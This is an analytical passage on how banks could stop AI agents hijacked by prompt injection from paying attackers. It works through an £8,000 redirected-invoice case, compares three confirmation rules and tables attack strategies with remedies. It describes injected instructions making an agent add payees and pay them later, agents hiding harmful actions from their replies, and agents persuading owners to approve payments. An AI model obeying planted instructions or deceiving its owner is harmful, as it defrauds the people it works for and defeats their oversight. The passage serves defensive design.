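On Monday, the agent reads an email with a hidden instruction and adds the attacker's bank account as a payee under the name of the company's printing supplier. On Friday, a genuine £8,000 invoice arrives from the supplier, and the agent sends the money to the attacker's account.

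Under release on silence, the recipient has been trusted since Tuesday, so the money leaves immediately. It also leaves immediately if the owner has to confirm held payments, because the recipient was added four days ago and the bank therefore doesn't hold the payment or ask the owner about it. Only the third rule stops the payment, because the owner hasn't confirmed the recipient. The recipient still counts as new on Friday, and the £8,000 stays in the account.

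The downsides depend on how quickly the owner responds. Suppose the agent requests each payment as soon as it adds the recipient, and the owner confirms six of the eight genuine new recipients after 6 hours and the other two after 60 hours, because those two arrive before a weekend.

| | Release on silence | Confirm held payments | Trust from confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pays at once, owner doesn't notice | Not stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
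| Agent adds the recipient days earlier | Not stopped | Not stopped | Stopped |
| Agent uses the owner's trusted device | Not stopped | Stopped if the device isn't exempt | Stopped if the device isn't exempt |
| Agent reassures the owner | Not stopped | Depends on the owner | Depends on the owner, who has another day to reconsider |
| Average wait for a new recipient | 24 hours | 33 hours | 43.5 hours |
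| Confirmations per month | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The third rule adds about 20 hours to the average wait for a new recipient, compared with release on silence. Few suppliers would notice, since many invoices aren't due for weeks. The owner could also confirm a supplier when signing the contract, so the 24 hours end before the first invoice arrives.

If the bank dropped the 24-hour wait after confirmation, the average wait would fall to 19.5 hours, shorter than under release on silence. The rule would still stop an agent from paying unnoticed or ageing a recipient. But a deceived owner would lose the extra day in which they might reconsider, so a bank could keep that day for large payments only.

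Eight confirmations a month is manageable, but owners may start to approve them without checking. The app could point out anything odd, such as "Your agent added this account on Monday. You already pay a supplier with this name at another bank." That would make it much easier for owners to question the payee than a bare approval request would.

None of the three rules protects against a recipient the owner was right to confirm at first. A dishonest supplier could plant an instruction that makes the agent pay inflated invoices, and the bank would see only payments to a trusted account. The company would also need a limit on payment amounts, such as the one suggested earlier, which rises with a payee's history.

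### The strategies side by side

In the table, "shown in a product" means that someone demonstrated the step on a released AI product, and "inferred" means that it follows from other evidence but no one has tested it directly.

| Strategy | Human case | Evidence for agents | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting while the owner is unaware | Bartnett's thief waited out a seven-day delay | Shown in products and laboratories: a planted instruction takes effect later. Inferred: it outlasts a real hold | Cancel the request if the owner doesn't confirm it |
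| Preparing a trusted recipient | An attacker used a token approval 458 days after the victim signed it | Shown in a laboratory: a stored rule adds an outsider to a calendar event. Inferred: an agent saves a payee and pays it later | Count the recipient's age from the owner's confirmation |
| Acting from an exempt place or device | Criminals in Singapore controlled the victim's own phone | Shown in products: an agent follows an injected instruction while working for its user. Inferred: a bank skips a hold because it trusts the session | Apply the hold on every device, and confirm on one the agent can't operate |
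| Persuading the owner to let the action through | A caller coached the Co-op customer through four conversations with his bank | Shown in a laboratory: an agent leaves a harmful action out of its reply. Inferred, and the least tested: an agent talks its owner into approving a pending payment | Show the bank's own notice to the owner, with no input from the agent |
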